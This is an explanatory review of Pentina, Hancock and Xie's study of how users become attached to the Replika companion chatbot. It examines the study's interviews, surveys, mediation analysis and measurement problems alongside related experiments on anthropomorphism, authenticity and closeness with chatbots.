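# How Users Form Attachments to the Replika Chatbot: The Study by Pentina, Hancock and Xie (2023)

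## What the study asked and how it was done

Social chatbots offer conversation and company rather than help with a task. Replika, which the San Francisco company Luka launched in 2017, is among the best known. In *Exploring relationship development with social chatbots*, Pentina, Hancock and Xie (2023) asked how people become attached to it. Attachment here means an emotional bond with someone or something that serves as a source of comfort and security. They found that users who saw Replika as human-like and authentic talked to it more as they would to friends or family. Users who talked to it this way were more attached to it, especially if they had come to the app for company. "Authentic" here means that the user feels the chatbot is what it claims to be, an AI that learns, is unique and acts on its own.

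Pentina, Hancock and Xie first interviewed users, then built a model from the interviews and tested it in two surveys. They published the article in *Computers in Human Behavior* on 10 December 2022, but it belongs to the 2023 volume, so some references give the earlier year.

### Replika at the time of the study

Eugenia Kuyda had the idea for Replika in 2015 after her best friend died in a traffic accident, according to *Could a chatbot be your friend or romantic partner?*, an article from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. Kuyda, who was working at a chatbot company, made a chatbot that resembled the friend and later developed the technology so that anyone could create a companion. *I tell him everything that I do*, by Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues, reports that people had downloaded the app more than 20 million times by early 2023.

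New users gave the chatbot a name and a gender before chatting. They could also choose a type of relationship (friend, romantic partner, mentor) or leave it open. Chatting earned experience points that raised the chatbot's level, as in a video game. Users could vote each message up or down, and the company writes on the Replika blog that it uses these votes to fine-tune its language model. Users therefore helped shape the companion, which is relevant to whether it seemed unique.

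According to Pentina and colleagues, Replika used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, to compose new sentences, and another component to rank a set of possible responses and pick the best fit. This description may already have been out of date for some participants, because Henriksen and colleagues report that Luka replaced GPT-3 with its own model in 2021. People in different parts of the study may therefore have been talking to different software.

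The people Pentina and colleagues studied used a much simpler version of Replika than today's, mostly text on a phone. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority barred Replika from using Italians' personal data, and within days the company removed erotic conversation from the app. It later restored the feature for people who had joined before February 2023. Henriksen and colleagues read 111 Reddit discussions among Replika users, most of them from after these events, and found people describing such changes as they might describe betrayal or abandonment by a partner. On its website, the company describes a 2026 release as the first full rebuild of the platform, with 3D avatars, spoken conversation, video calls and a new memory system. It now reports more than 42 million users. The App Store listing also mentions internet access, image generation and a chatbot that checks in with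 the user unprompted.

### Two earlier studies that disagreed

Pentina, Hancock and Xie started from two earlier studies with opposite findings. Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis (2021), at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, followed 118 people who chatted with Mitsuku, a prize-winning social chatbot now called Kuki, and found that every measure of the relationship fell over three weeks. Marita Skjuve and colleagues (2021) interviewed 18 Replika users, who described friendships that had started out of curiosity and deepened.

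The details make the contradiction less stark. The Mitsuku participants, most of them students, talked to the chatbot because researchers had asked them to. They had seven conversations of at least five minutes each. In *Interview on chatbots* (van Zundert, 2019), Croes and Antheunis said that the first meeting had gone well, but that participants generally felt disappointed after a few chats. Mitsuku repeated itself and barely recalled earlier conversations. It also kept mentioning that it was a robot, which the researchers thought was necessary but didn't help a friendship form.

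*I Am in Your Computer While We Talk to Each Other* (2022) analyzes 420 conversations from the same experiment, coded utterance by utterance. The chatbot asked more questions than the participants did, while the participants disclosed more about themselves, including more intimate things. The share of the chatbot's utterances that were about itself fell from 28 percent in the first conversation to 20 percent in the seventh, but the participants' rate of disclosure did not change significantly.

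Skjuve's interviewees had started using Replika on their own. According to SINTEF, she recruited eleven men and seven women, on average 36 years old, through places such as Facebook pages for Replika users. Most had not been looking for a close relationship, but almost all said they now had one, and one said they could never bring themselves to delete the chatbot. Several liked being able to talk without fear of judgement. These answers are not very surprising, because she interviewed people who had already befriended the chatbot, and people who got bored with the app after a week do not stay on its Facebook page.

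The two studies differ in their software, in how long people had used the chatbot and in whether they had chosen to use it. Any of these differences could explain the opposite results. Pentina and colleagues instead looked for an explanation in the user's mind, asking what a person has to see in the chatbot, and want from it, to become attached.

### The model

Pentina, Hancock and Xie combined five lines of theory. According to research on "computers as social actors", people apply social rules to machines that show some human traits. Parasocial interaction is the one-sided familiarity that viewers develop with, say, a television presenter who doesn't know them. Social penetration theory explains closeness through disclosure, which grows in breadth (more topics, such as work and hobbies) and in depth (feelings, fears, relationships). Attachment theory, which psychologists first developed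 for infants and their carers, concerns the bonds people turn to for comfort and security, especially under stress. The uses-and-gratifications approach comes from media research and starts from people's reasons for using a medium.

The model developed from the interviews uses two easily confused statistical terms, mediator and moderator. A mediator is the thing through which a cause has its effect. If rain makes people late for work by slowing traffic, traffic is a mediator. A moderator changes how large the effect is. If rain delays drivers badly but hardly delays people who take the underground, the means of travel is a moderator.

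In the study, the place of the rain goes to two perceptions. The first is anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits, motives, intentions or emotions to something that is not human. The second is authenticity in the sense given above. The authors' five hypotheses amount to one chain with a condition attached:

- Users who find Replika more human-like interact with it more socially.
- Users who find it more authentic do so too.
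- More social interaction goes with stronger attachment.
- Social interaction is the mediator, so the two perceptions lead to attachment by way of it.
- The user's motive is the moderator, and the chain is stronger in people who came for company.

Pentina, Hancock and Xie use their own term, "AI social interaction", for two-way exchange and disclosure that resembles talking with friends or family. A user who only asked Replika for trivia would score low on it, even after a long session.

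The order of the links is open to dispute. Christoforakos, Feicht and colleagues (2021), in *Connect With Me*, had 58 people in Germany talk to Replika for at least five minutes a day over two weeks, starting in August 2020. In their analysis, people who interacted more intensely found the chatbot more human-like, and through that felt more connected to it. Human-likeness is the mediator there, whereas Pentina and colleagues put it at the start. Both accounts could be right, since a good conversation may make the chatbot seem more human, which may in turn invite more conversation. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to track the same people over time and see which change comes first, or alter one of the variables.

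### Who took part

| Part of the study | People kept | Where they came from | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview study | 14 | 47 people invited on Reddit | Interviews of 40 to 60 minutes |
| Student survey | 62 of 65 | Students | Used Replika for two weeks on instruction, then answered a questionnaire |
| User survey | 123 of 131 | Reddit and Facebook groups | Answered a questionnaire about the Replika they already had |

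Two researchers coded the interviews by labeling passages and grouping the labels into broader themes. They then checked their interpretation with three of the interviewees, which guards against researchers hearing what they expected to hear. This check does not correct for any bias in who agreed to talk, and some 70 percent of the people invited gave no interview.

The user survey's participants were 38 years old on average, and 57 percent were men. Skjuve's interviewees had a similar profile, as one would expect since both studies recruited in similar places.

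Pentina and colleagues use the phrase "representative populations" in their abstract, but their recruitment does not support it. They did not draw a random sample of Replika users, and the forums include only a small fraction of them. Henriksen and colleagues report that the main Replika forum on Reddit had about 80,000 members in 2024, which is less than half a percent of the more than 20 million downloads a year earlier. Many downloads never lead to regular use, but the gap is still very large. Henriksen and colleagues say their own Reddit material leaves out users who discuss the app elsewhere or not at all, and that without demographic data they could not judge how representative it was. The same caution applies here, and people who had given up on Replika were also unlikely to see the invitation.

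The absence of people who had stopped using Replika could distort the results in either direction. Some of them may have found the chatbot human-like and chatted with it freely, but never grown fond of it. Leaving them out would make the survey overstate how reliably social interaction leads to attachment. Others probably found it mechanical, said little to it and felt nothing, as the model predicts. Leaving them out would make the correlations too weak. It is impossible to tell which group was larger from the responses of people who stayed.

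The student survey partly corrects this problem. The students used the app because they were told to, not because they already liked it, and those who got bored still answered the survey at the end. However, they don't represent the people who usually seek out a companion chatbot well, and they used the app for only two weeks. Pairing the two surveys still makes sense. The student survey resembles the Mitsuku experiment, in which people chatted because researchers asked them to, while the user survey resembles Skjuve's study of people who had chosen to use the app. This time both groups used the same app, so if the model holds in both, the difference between assigned and voluntary users cannot fully explain the earlier studies' different findings.

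The design is also somewhat circular, because Pentina, Hancock and Xie built their model from what Reddit users said and then tested it partly on Reddit users. The students were the only participants from outside Reddit.

### The limits the authors name

Pentina and colleagues acknowledge that their samples are small. A sample of 62 has an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation is about 0.35 or higher, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. With 123 people, the threshold drops to about 0.25. Testing for moderators usually requires far larger samples than testing for simple correlations, because it involves comparing the strength of relations. If the student survey did not detect an effect, that is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

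Pentina, Hancock and Xie also studied only one app, during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people had less human company than usual and may have become attached more easily. A comparison with people who started using Replika in an ordinary year would help test this, but the study didn't include one.

The study's most consequential limitation is its lack of longitudinal or experimental data. The researchers did not follow attachment as it grew or give some people a more human-like Replika than others. Their evidence for the "development" in the title therefore comes from what interviewees remembered and from correlations between questionnaire answers.

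In a later, related experiment, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 183 people to a companion chatbot or a control group for 21 days. Overall, chatbot use had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. However, people with a stronger wish to connect saw the chatbot as more human-like, and those who saw it that way reported a greater impact on their dealings with family and friends. Motive and human-likeness, two ingredients of the Pentina model, were thus linked here too, though the outcome was people's social lives rather than their attachment to the chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned who used a chatbot but not how human-like each person found it, so the same doubt about cause and effect applies to the findings on human-likeness.

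The proof copy that one author uploaded also contains small reporting errors. It gives the student sample as 62 people in the methods and 52 in the limitations, and two of the 14 interviewees do not meet the study's entry criteria. Those two interviews are unlikely to have changed the themes much. The sample size matters more to anyone recalculating the student results, because a correlation of 0.26 is statistically significant by the usual test with 62 people but not with 52.

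## How human-like and how authentic users find Replika

Some of the people Pentina and colleagues interviewed were fond of Replika without mistaking it for a person. Human-likeness alone does not explain their fondness well, which is a good reason to start the model with both perceived human-likeness and perceived authenticity.

Users can anthropomorphize Replika, for example by thinking that it means well or sulks, even when they know it is software.

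AI authenticity is a user's belief that Replika, as an AI, learns from their conversations, differs from other people's Replikas and comes up with its own replies. None of this requires it to resemble a human. Conversely, a customer service bot with a human name and photo may seem human-like at first but still give everyone stock answers.

### Four interviewees

One interviewee, whom Pentina, Hancock and Xie call AAE, is very attached to her Replika even though she knows it is an AI and discusses this with it. In the Dutch experiment, by contrast, Mitsuku's habit of mentioning that it was a robot did not help participants befriend it. AAE may still find her Replika both very authentic and very human-like. Someone who asks a chatbot what it is like to be an AI is treating it as having a view of itself, which is a human trait.

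AAC is a clearer case, because he came to trust the chatbot more once its flaws convinced him that no human was typing. According to the model, people interact more socially with a chatbot they find more human-like, but AAC warmed to Replika because it seemed less human. His reaction makes sense if he wanted a listener who could not judge him or pass on what he said.

AAJ suspected that Replika recycled conversations, and held back personal details. This fits the model, in which people who find the chatbot less authentic disclose less to it. But AAJ may also have been protecting their privacy, because if Replika reuses what people tell it, a secret might turn up in a stranger's chat. A user could have that worry even if the chatbot seemed unique in every other way.

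AAY did not think anyone could be friends with something that is not human. This sounds more like a principle about friendship than an impression of the app, though it could be counted as low anthropomorphism. A more convincing Replika might not change AAY's mind, because it would still not be human.

Four people are too few to show how common any of these attitudes is, but their answers show that a user can find Replika less human and trust it more, so the distinction is worth making. It is less certain that a questionnaire can detect it.

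### How far the survey scales overlap

Survey participants rated Replika on short scales. For anthropomorphism, they judged, for example, whether it was machine-like or human-like and whether it had a mind of its own. For authenticity, they judged whether it was fake or real, common or unique, and the same as other users' bots or tailored to the participant.

In the user survey, scores for how human-like and how authentic people found Replika had a correlation of about 0.73. The square of that correlation is about 0.53, which means that differences in how human-like people found Replika account for about half of the variation in how authentic they found it.

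People's answers to a question differ partly because their perceptions differ, and partly because they read the wording differently or answer carelessly. On average, the two perceptions account for 57 and 55 percent of the variation in answers to their own questions. By a common rule of thumb, the overlap between the scales is acceptable if both figures are higher than the variance the scales share. Otherwise, the questions for one perception may be tied at least as closely to the other perception as to each other, and the researchers may have measured the same perception twice.

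The scales pass by narrow margins of four points and two points. With 123 people, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.63 to 0.80, or a shared variance of 40 to 64 percent. The scales would fail at the upper end of that range.

The wording of the questions probably adds to the overlap. The authors intend "real" and "genuine" to mean "really an AI that learns", but a user may take them to mean "like a real person". In the Godspeed questionnaire, which robotics researchers developed in 2009 to measure impressions of robots, a very similar question, rated from fake to natural, is part of the human-likeness score. The study's anthropomorphism scale also includes having a mind of one's own, which is close to acting on one's own, a part of the definition of authenticity. Only the questions about being unique and tuned to the user seem to measure authenticity alone.

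Fondness may also raise both scores. People who like their Replika may choose the more flattering answer each time, whatever the question.

Users like AAC are not necessarily rare. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 still leaves about a quarter of users above average on one scale and below average on the other, compared with half if the scales were unrelated. But the overlap makes it hard to tell which perception matters. The study would have needed roughly twice as many people to estimate the separate effect of each perception as precisely as if the two were unrelated. Rupprechter and Dienlin, in *It's her! Investigating relationship development with social AI chatbots*, treat the two perceptions as parts of a single broader factor.

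Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, had 52 students in Singapore chat with ChatGPT as a friend for five evenings and write a journal for another five, in random order. After the chatting week, the students rated AI as more empathetic (68 against 52 out of 100) and somewhat more alive (3.28 against 3.00 out of 5). They also rated it as slightly more human-like (3.20 against 2.98), but that difference was not statistically significant. Ho and colleagues suggest that users may regard chatbots as a separate kind of living entity rather than as human-like. They call authenticity crucial to relationships with chatbots but did not measure it.

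That would fit the distinction Pentina and colleagues draw. However, the gains were similar, at 0.28 points for aliveness and 0.22 for human-likeness. Only one was statistically significant, but both were close to the threshold.

### Three weeks of Replika or word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Princeton researchers Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano followed people over a longer period. One group chatted with Replika for at least 10 minutes a day, and the control group spent the same time on the *New York Times* word games Wordle, Connections and the Mini Crossword. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof. The 155 who finished did their task 6.6 days a week on average.

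Replika had no significant overall effect on people's social lives. But the chatbot group reported a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two weeks, though not at the end.

Guingrich and Graziano asked people in the chatbot group 22 questions about how human-like they found Replika, such as whether it was conscious, could feel pain or love, and could remember or plan. These ratings had a correlation of 0.52 with the size of the effect people thought Replika had on their social lives. Those who saw it as more human-like also tended to call its effect more helpful.

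There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, the benefits reported by people who found Replika more human-like did not show up on a separate 18-question scale of social health, where their scores did not differ significantly from the rest. Second, the same link appeared, though more weakly (0.33), among people who had played the word games. Few people form friendships with games like Wordle, so some of the correlation probably reflects a tendency to give high ratings on questionnaires.

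Guingrich and Graziano also did not manipulate how human-like Replika seemed. People who saw it as more human-like already wanted company more on the first day, before they knew what their task would be (a correlation of 0.40). Loneliness was almost uncorrelated with seeing Replika as human-like (0.03). The wish for company may have led people both to see Replika as human-like and to feel that it affected their lives, without one perception causing the other. In the model of Pentina and colleagues, this motive is instead a moderator.

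The experiment contains little about attachment itself. Guingrich and Graziano have a section on "Attachment to Companion Chatbots", but they did not use an attachment scale. Instead, they asked participants four weeks later whether they had continued their task. Of the 65 people in each group who replied, 14 (22 percent) had continued with Replika and 40 (62 percent) with the word games. At that point, 6 were still using Replika and 26 were still playing the games.

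These figures are evidence against the idea that Replika is unusually habit-forming for people who did not seek it out. They are a poor guide to attachment, because a person can use something every day without turning to it for comfort, or grow fond of a chatbot but stop using it when the payments end. The researchers had also, sensibly, asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive or identifying. In Pentina and colleagues' model, disclosure is part of how attachment develops, so this rule may have kept attachment low.

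### Changing what people believe about the chatbot

Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, tested whether perceiving a mind in Replika has effects of its own by trying to change that perception. They recruited 46 people at places such as fairs, shopping venues and a museum, and had them chat for 15 minutes with a Replika called Jackie. Before the chat, half read that Jackie's warmth came from a "deep mind and emotion", while the other half read that there was no mind or emotion behind it.

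People who had read about a mind rated Jackie higher as a companion they could feel in tune with, but not as one that might inspire or improve them. Both groups were skeptical overall, and it is unclear how many people believed what they had read. Afterwards, 12 of the 23 people in the "mind" group agreed that Jackie was a warm, empathetic entity, compared with 6 of 23 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The higher rating is in line with what Pentina and colleagues would expect, but the sample was small, and Banks and Li measured first impressions of a possible companion but not attachment.

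A larger experiment varied a simpler belief, whether the partner was a human or an AI. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had university students in Germany exchange written answers with an unseen partner for about 15 minutes. The questions were personal, such as what they valued most in a friendship. All the partner's replies were written in advance, some by real students and the others by PaLM 2, a Google language model, in the role of fictional students.

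Among 334 participants who answered the personal questions, the researchers told some that their partner was human and others that it was an AI, regardless of who had written the replies. Because the same replies appeared under both labels, any difference between the groups should come from what participants believed about their partner.

Participants rated closeness by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, each showing more overlap than the last. The average rating was 4.17 when they thought their partner was human and 3.72 when they thought it was an AI, a small difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Participants also wrote answers about 8 percent shorter when they thought their partner was an AI, which Kleinert and colleagues take as a sign that they were less motivated.

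Participants felt closer to their partner as the conversation went on, whether the partner was labelled an AI (a rise of about 1.0 point) or a human (about 1.2 points). When they believed the partner was human, they felt closer after reading the AI's replies than after reading those of real students (4.48 against 3.85), apparently because the AI's replies disclosed more.

Knowing that a partner was an AI weakened closeness but did not prevent it, so AAE is not unusual in that respect. Because the researchers randomly assigned what participants believed about their partner, this is the best evidence here that people can bond with a chatbot they know is an AI. But it covers only the first 15 minutes, and feeling closer to someone after a personal conversation is much less than relying on them for comfort and security. The experiment also had no group without a partner, so answering personal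 questions may itself have caused part of the rise in closeness.

The AI label may have made the partner seem less authentic as well as less human. Under that label, the partner still presented itself as a 25-year-old student with a home, studies and memories, and participants presumably realized that this student did not exist. AAE's Replika, by contrast, talks with her about being an AI. Kleinert and colleagues did not vary humanness and authenticity separately, so some of the closeness lost under the AI label may have been due to the invented life story.

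## Whether social interaction turns perception into attachment

According to Pentina and colleagues, human-likeness leads to attachment mainly through friend-like exchange and disclosure, which they call AI social interaction. By this account, someone who finds Replika very human-like but uses it only to practice English would probably not become very attached.

Pentina, Hancock and Xie distinguish AI social interaction from two older concepts. Parasocial interaction is one-sided, whereas Replika answers every message. Social presence is the sense of dealing with a real, intelligent partner, which a single greeting can create before the user has disclosed anything. AI social interaction is supposed to describe the exchange itself, though the three are hard to separate in a questionnaire.

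### The calculation

In the user survey, each additional point in Replika's rating for human-likeness was associated with 0.63 points more social interaction. Among people who found Replika equally human-like, each additional point of social interaction was associated with 0.74 points more attachment. Multiplying the two gives the indirect path, 0.63 × 0.74 = 0.47, which is the difference in attachment associated with human-likeness through social interaction. The interval around this estimate runs from 0.25 to 0.68, so the size is uncertain, but zero is unlikely.

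The direct path from human-likeness to attachment, meaning the link that remains after accounting for interaction, was only 0.07 and not statistically significant, so nearly all of the link ran through interaction. For authenticity, the indirect path was 0.33 and the direct path 0.39, so less than half of the link ran through interaction. This is plausible, because people can be attached to something they regard as genuine and unique, such as an old guitar, without talking to it.

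The user survey does not rule out a direct effect of human-likeness, because it was too small to detect a small effect reliably. In *The Character Code*, a master's thesis that adapts the Pentina model, Rupprechter (2024) simulated how many participants such a study needs. With 126 participants, almost the same number as in the survey, a direct effect of 0.1 would reach statistical significance only 39 percent of the time. Detecting it reliably would take about 600.

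In the student survey, the indirect paths were weaker, at 0.28 for human-likeness and 0.18 for authenticity. The interval for authenticity starts at 0.001, so it barely excludes zero. Researchers usually compute such intervals by resampling their participants thousands of times, and a second run could easily have moved the lower end below zero. The student data are therefore better evidence for the path from human-likeness than for the path from authenticity.

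### Does the scale measure interaction or closeness?

Pentina, Hancock and Xie call social interaction a behavior, but only one of the five items on their scale, about sharing secrets, is about what users do. The other four cover how mutual the exchange feels or how much it is like having a friend or relative. People who agree that "My Replika is like a friend" have already described a bond, so if they also score high on attachment, the survey has partly measured the same thing twice.

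This could also be why the direct path was so weak. If the researchers had replaced the interaction scale with a question about how fond people were of Replika, fondness would probably have accounted for most of the link between human-likeness and attachment. That result would explain very little, because fondness is a large part of attachment.

Rupprechter, Dienlin and Hartmann (2026) make the same objection in *AI-RP*. They call the path coefficient of 0.74 from interaction to attachment implausibly large and attribute it to measuring the relationship twice. In earlier work by two of them, the corresponding figure was 0.73 with a similar questionnaire but about 0.20 with measures closer to behavior.

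Their comparison treats 0.74 as a standardized coefficient, meaning one adjusted for how widely people's answers vary, but Pentina and colleagues do not say that it is. If it is in questionnaire points instead, it is not directly comparable with 0.20 and may be less extreme than it looks. The objection to the wording of the questions holds either way.

Rupprechter, Dienlin and Hartmann propose taking four measures from chat logs and usage data instead. Breadth is the range of topics, depth is how personal the user gets, and frequency is how often and how long the user chats. Quality is whether the user treats the chatbot as a partner or a tool. For example, a user who types "summarize the article" is treating it as a tool, while one who adds "please", a name and thanks is treating it as a partner.

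They would treat these measures as parts of communication that need not increase together. A user may thank the chatbot constantly but tell it nothing personal, or discuss a divorce with it once and never come back.

Chat logs would be a clear improvement, and the Dutch researchers who coded 420 Mitsuku conversations have shown that analyzing them is feasible. But logs would not completely separate behavior from closeness. People may use a pet name for the chatbot because they are already attached to it, in which case the quality score would partly measure attachment. People with the most intimate conversations may also be the least willing to share them.

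### Which comes first

Because the surveys did not follow people over time, attachment could also influence the earlier steps in the chain. A person who has become attached to Replika may confide in it more and come to see it as more human. The same multiplication can be done with the arrows reversed, so it cannot show which direction is correct.

Chat logs would help here because they are dated, so researchers could compare them with weekly measures of attachment. Rupprechter, Dienlin and Hartmann propose a framework with the same basic order as the Pentina model, but they accept that attachment may in turn affect both perception and communication.

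This uncertainty easily gets lost when others cite the study. *Exploring the Impact of Anthropomorphism in Role-Playing AI Chatbots on Media Dependency* (2024) summarizes the model as one in which human-likeness and "perceived realism" can increase attachment. This summary assumes a causal direction that the surveys did not establish. It also changes the meaning of authenticity, since a chatbot can be a genuine AI without being realistic as a person.

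### Testing both perceptions together

The path from interaction to attachment has different values in the analyses of human-likeness and authenticity. A single analysis of both perceptions would have produced one value, so Pentina and colleagues apparently tested them separately. People who find Replika human-like also tend to find it authentic, so each indirect path may include some of the other perception's effect.

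Rupprechter tested them together in a survey of 163 users of Character.AI, where people create and chat with characters, many based on fiction or celebrities. The participants came from Reddit forums and the Instagram followers of six influencers. Nearly three-quarters were women, and a similar share were under 25, whereas the Replika users were older and mostly male.

| Path in Rupprechter's model | Standardized coefficient |
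|---|---|
| Human-likeness to interaction | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Authenticity to interaction | 0.33 |
| Interaction to attachment | 0.73 |
| Authenticity to attachment, through interaction | 0.24 |
| Authenticity to attachment, directly | 0.01 (not significant) |

Authenticity still had an indirect effect, but human-likeness had no significant effect. Authenticity's direct effect, which was substantial in the Replika survey, was practically zero.

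Considered alone, human-likeness would have looked important here too, because its correlation with interaction was 0.56. But it also had a correlation of 0.76 with authenticity, which had a correlation of 0.67 with interaction. From these three figures, one can calculate that holding only authenticity constant reduces the coefficient for human-likeness from 0.56 to about 0.12, while authenticity keeps a coefficient of about 0.58. If the Replika data follow the same pattern, much of the 0.47 attributed to human-likeness should be attributed to authenticity.

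They may not behave in the same way. Rupprechter measured human-likeness with questions designed for robots, and suggests that these may not suit text chatbots well. Human-likeness may also matter less when the partner is a fictional character. When two predictors overlap this much, modest differences between samples can change which one appears stronger.

The thesis also does not solve the problem with the interaction scale. Its own scale includes items about caring what happens to the chatbot and seeing it as a friend, and scores on it correlated at 0.83 with attachment. Heavy use of the app correlated with attachment at only 0.41. Time spent is a crude measure, since an hour of role-play and an hour of confession count the same. Still, the gap suggests that much of the 0.73 path arises because the interaction and attachment scales both include questions about feelings.

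In *It's her! Investigating relationship development with social AI chatbots*, Rupprechter and Dienlin tested a related model on a larger sample of 598 users from 64 countries. They combined human-likeness, authenticity and social presence into one broad factor, which avoids having to separate their effects, and found that it strongly predicted attachment. Interaction and what users said they got out of the chatbot mediated only part of this effect, whereas Pentina and colleagues reported nearly complete mediation for human-likeness.

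Rupprechter and Dienlin preregistered their plan, which makes it harder to choose an analysis for its result but cannot show which variable came first. In the thesis, questions about social presence were part of the interaction scale, while here social presence is one of the perceptions that precede interaction. If the same impression can be the cause in one study and part of the mediator in another, the steps are less separate than they appear in the diagrams.

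### Users who came for company

Of the 123 people in the user survey, 70 used Replika mainly for company. Their average attachment score was 5.89, compared with about 4.9 for the others. Pentina, Hancock and Xie also expected social interaction to be more strongly linked to attachment in this group.

Pentina and colleagues tested this by estimating how much the gap in attachment between the two groups changes with each point of social interaction. The estimate was 0.39, so the gap changes by 3 × 0.39 = 1.17 points between interaction scores of 3 and 6. If the positive sign means a change in favor of people who came for company, a half-point lead for them at a score of 3 would grow to about 1.7 points at 6. But they write that the role of motive fades above a score of 5.23, where that lead should be large.

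There are two ways to reconcile these statements. People who came for company may be less attached than the others when they interact little, and catch up as they interact more. They could still have a higher average if most of them interact a lot. Alternatively, the researchers may have coded the other users as 1, in which case the positive sign means that attachment rises faster with interaction among those users. The lead of people who came for company would then shrink as interaction rises, which fits the remark about 5.23. But interaction would also be less strongly linked to attachment in people who came for company, the opposite of the hypothesis.

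The difference in average attachment does not depend on this calculation, so it is the safer result. But it may not mean that the original motive led to attachment, because participants reported their motive after they had been using Replika, and their reasons may have changed. Skjuve's interviewees, for example, often started out of curiosity but might later have said they used it for company.

Users' motives may also have an earlier effect, on the interaction itself. In Rupprechter's thesis, people with stronger social motives scored higher on interaction (0.48), while those looking for information scored lower (-0.19). The first figure may be too high, because one of the questions used to measure social motives is whether the chatbot understands the user better than other people do, which is closer to a judgment of the relationship than a reason for starting one.

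Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* examined who finds chatbots human-like. It compared two regression models, one of which kept 20 predictors. Among the predictors that did not measure people's views of AI, only the wish to connect remained significant in both models. Treating motive only as a moderator of the last step may therefore miss much of its effect.

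### Changing how the chatbot replies

Experiments can answer some questions that surveys leave open. In *Can humans feel connected to AI?*, Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva (2026) varied the chatbot's style and the topics of conversation. Dolan (2026) describes the two experiments in more detail in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*.

In the first study, 163 people in Italy chatted for eight minutes about anything they liked. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to be warm and empathetic, others to a factual one that avoided emotional language, and the rest to the standard version. Those who talked to the warm chatbot felt closer to it and thought it more capable of emotion. The standard version was rated about the same as the factual one.

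Because the researchers controlled the style of the replies, the results are good evidence that the way a chatbot talks affects how close people feel to it. But the warm replies raised both closeness and the impression that the chatbot could feel, and either may have contributed to the other, so the results do not show that perceived human-likeness comes before closeness.

The second experiment, with 158 people, comes closer to testing the middle of the Pentina model. The chatbot asked either small-talk questions or personal ones adapted from an exercise for creating closeness between strangers. Again, some participants received warm replies and others factual ones. Telari and colleagues found that personal questions led people to disclose more. People who disclosed more felt better understood and cared for, and those who felt this way felt closer to the chatbot. Personal questions increased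 closeness only indirectly, through disclosure and feeling understood and cared for, and the style of the replies mattered more than the depth of the questions.

The researchers assigned the questions but did not control how much people disclosed or how understood they felt, so the evidence for the later steps is still correlational. Like the experiment by Kleinert and colleagues, this one measured closeness after one short conversation, not attachment.

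Even so, the results support the idea that confiding in a chatbot brings people closer to it, provided it responds well. Two people could tell a chatbot the same secret and feel very differently about the chatbot afterwards, depending on how it replied. The four measures that Rupprechter, Dienlin and Hartmann want to take from chat logs all describe the user's side of the conversation, so researchers would also have to code the chatbot's replies to capture this difference.

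## Attachment and emotional dependence

Pentina, Hancock and Xie take their idea of attachment from John Bowlby, a British psychiatrist who wanted to explain the bond between small children and their parents. In his theory, a child who feels threatened seeks protection from a particular person and calms down once that person is near. The psychologist Mary Ainsworth worked with Bowlby, and she and later researchers extended the theory to adults, who turn to friends and partners in much the same way.

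An attachment has three main functions. People try to stay close to the other person, turn to them for comfort when upset (a "safe haven"), and draw enough confidence from the bond to go out and explore (a "secure base"). Distress at separation is another sign of attachment. Xie and Pentina looked for all four in interviews with 14 Replika users for their 2022 paper, *Attachment Theory as a Framework to Understand Relationships with Social Chatbots*.

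| Part of attachment | In a small child | In the Replika interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Staying close | Keeps a parent in sight | Some kept the app open while they worked |
| Safe haven | Runs to a parent when frightened | Some talked to Replika when anxious or lonely, or to calm down before sleep |
| Secure base | Explores because a parent is nearby | Some said Replika encouraged them to open up to their friends |
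| Separation distress | Cries when the parent leaves | Attached users expected to be "really sad" if they had to stop |

These appear to be the same interviews that Pentina, Hancock and Xie used for their model, because the interviewees' codes, ages and Replika levels match. The two papers therefore interpret interviews with the same 14 people, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The 2022 paper mentions only 12 recruits from Reddit. The other two may be Xie and Pentina, who interviewed themselves about their own use of the app, or people they recruited later.

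The interviews best support the idea that users treated Replika as a safe haven. Most of the users had downloaded it because they were lonely, and some were in distress at the time. One was ill with no family around, and two had just been through a breakup. Staying close to Replika is weaker evidence of attachment, since people also keep their email open all day without being attached to it.

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that users of companion chatbots show all four signs of attachment, but calls the evidence that they use the chatbot as a secure base the most tentative.

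One interviewee went from feeling close to Replika to being indifferent and rude to it once social distancing rules eased. In Bowlby's theory, a child stops clinging when the danger passes but remains attached to the parent. This man seems to have lost the bond itself, so Replika may have been more of a stopgap for him than an attachment figure.

### How attached the participants were

Nine of the 14 interviewees reported some attachment or connection. The surveys measured attachment with three nearly identical statements along the lines of "I feel attached to my Replika". Someone who agrees with one will usually agree with the others, so the answers are consistent, but they show only whether a person feels a bond. They don't show whether people turn to Replika when upset, whether it gives them confidence in other parts of their lives, or whether the bond harms them. One interviewee, who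 said the time he spent with his chatbot was damaging his real life, could have given the same three answers as someone who enjoyed using Replika without being harmed.

The students' average attachment score was 3.46 after two weeks. The article gives two averages for the existing users, 5.43 in a table and 3.86 in the comparison with the students. The 3.86 is probably a mistake, because existing users who came for company averaged 5.89 and the others about 4.9, which makes the overall average about 5.5. The gap between existing users and students is therefore probably about 2 points rather than 0.4.

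Even a gap of that size cannot show that attachment grows with use. The users were older than the students, differed from them in loneliness and had chosen the app themselves. People who never became fond of Replika had probably stopped using it before the survey, so the users' average attachment could be higher than the students' even if nobody's attachment ever changed.

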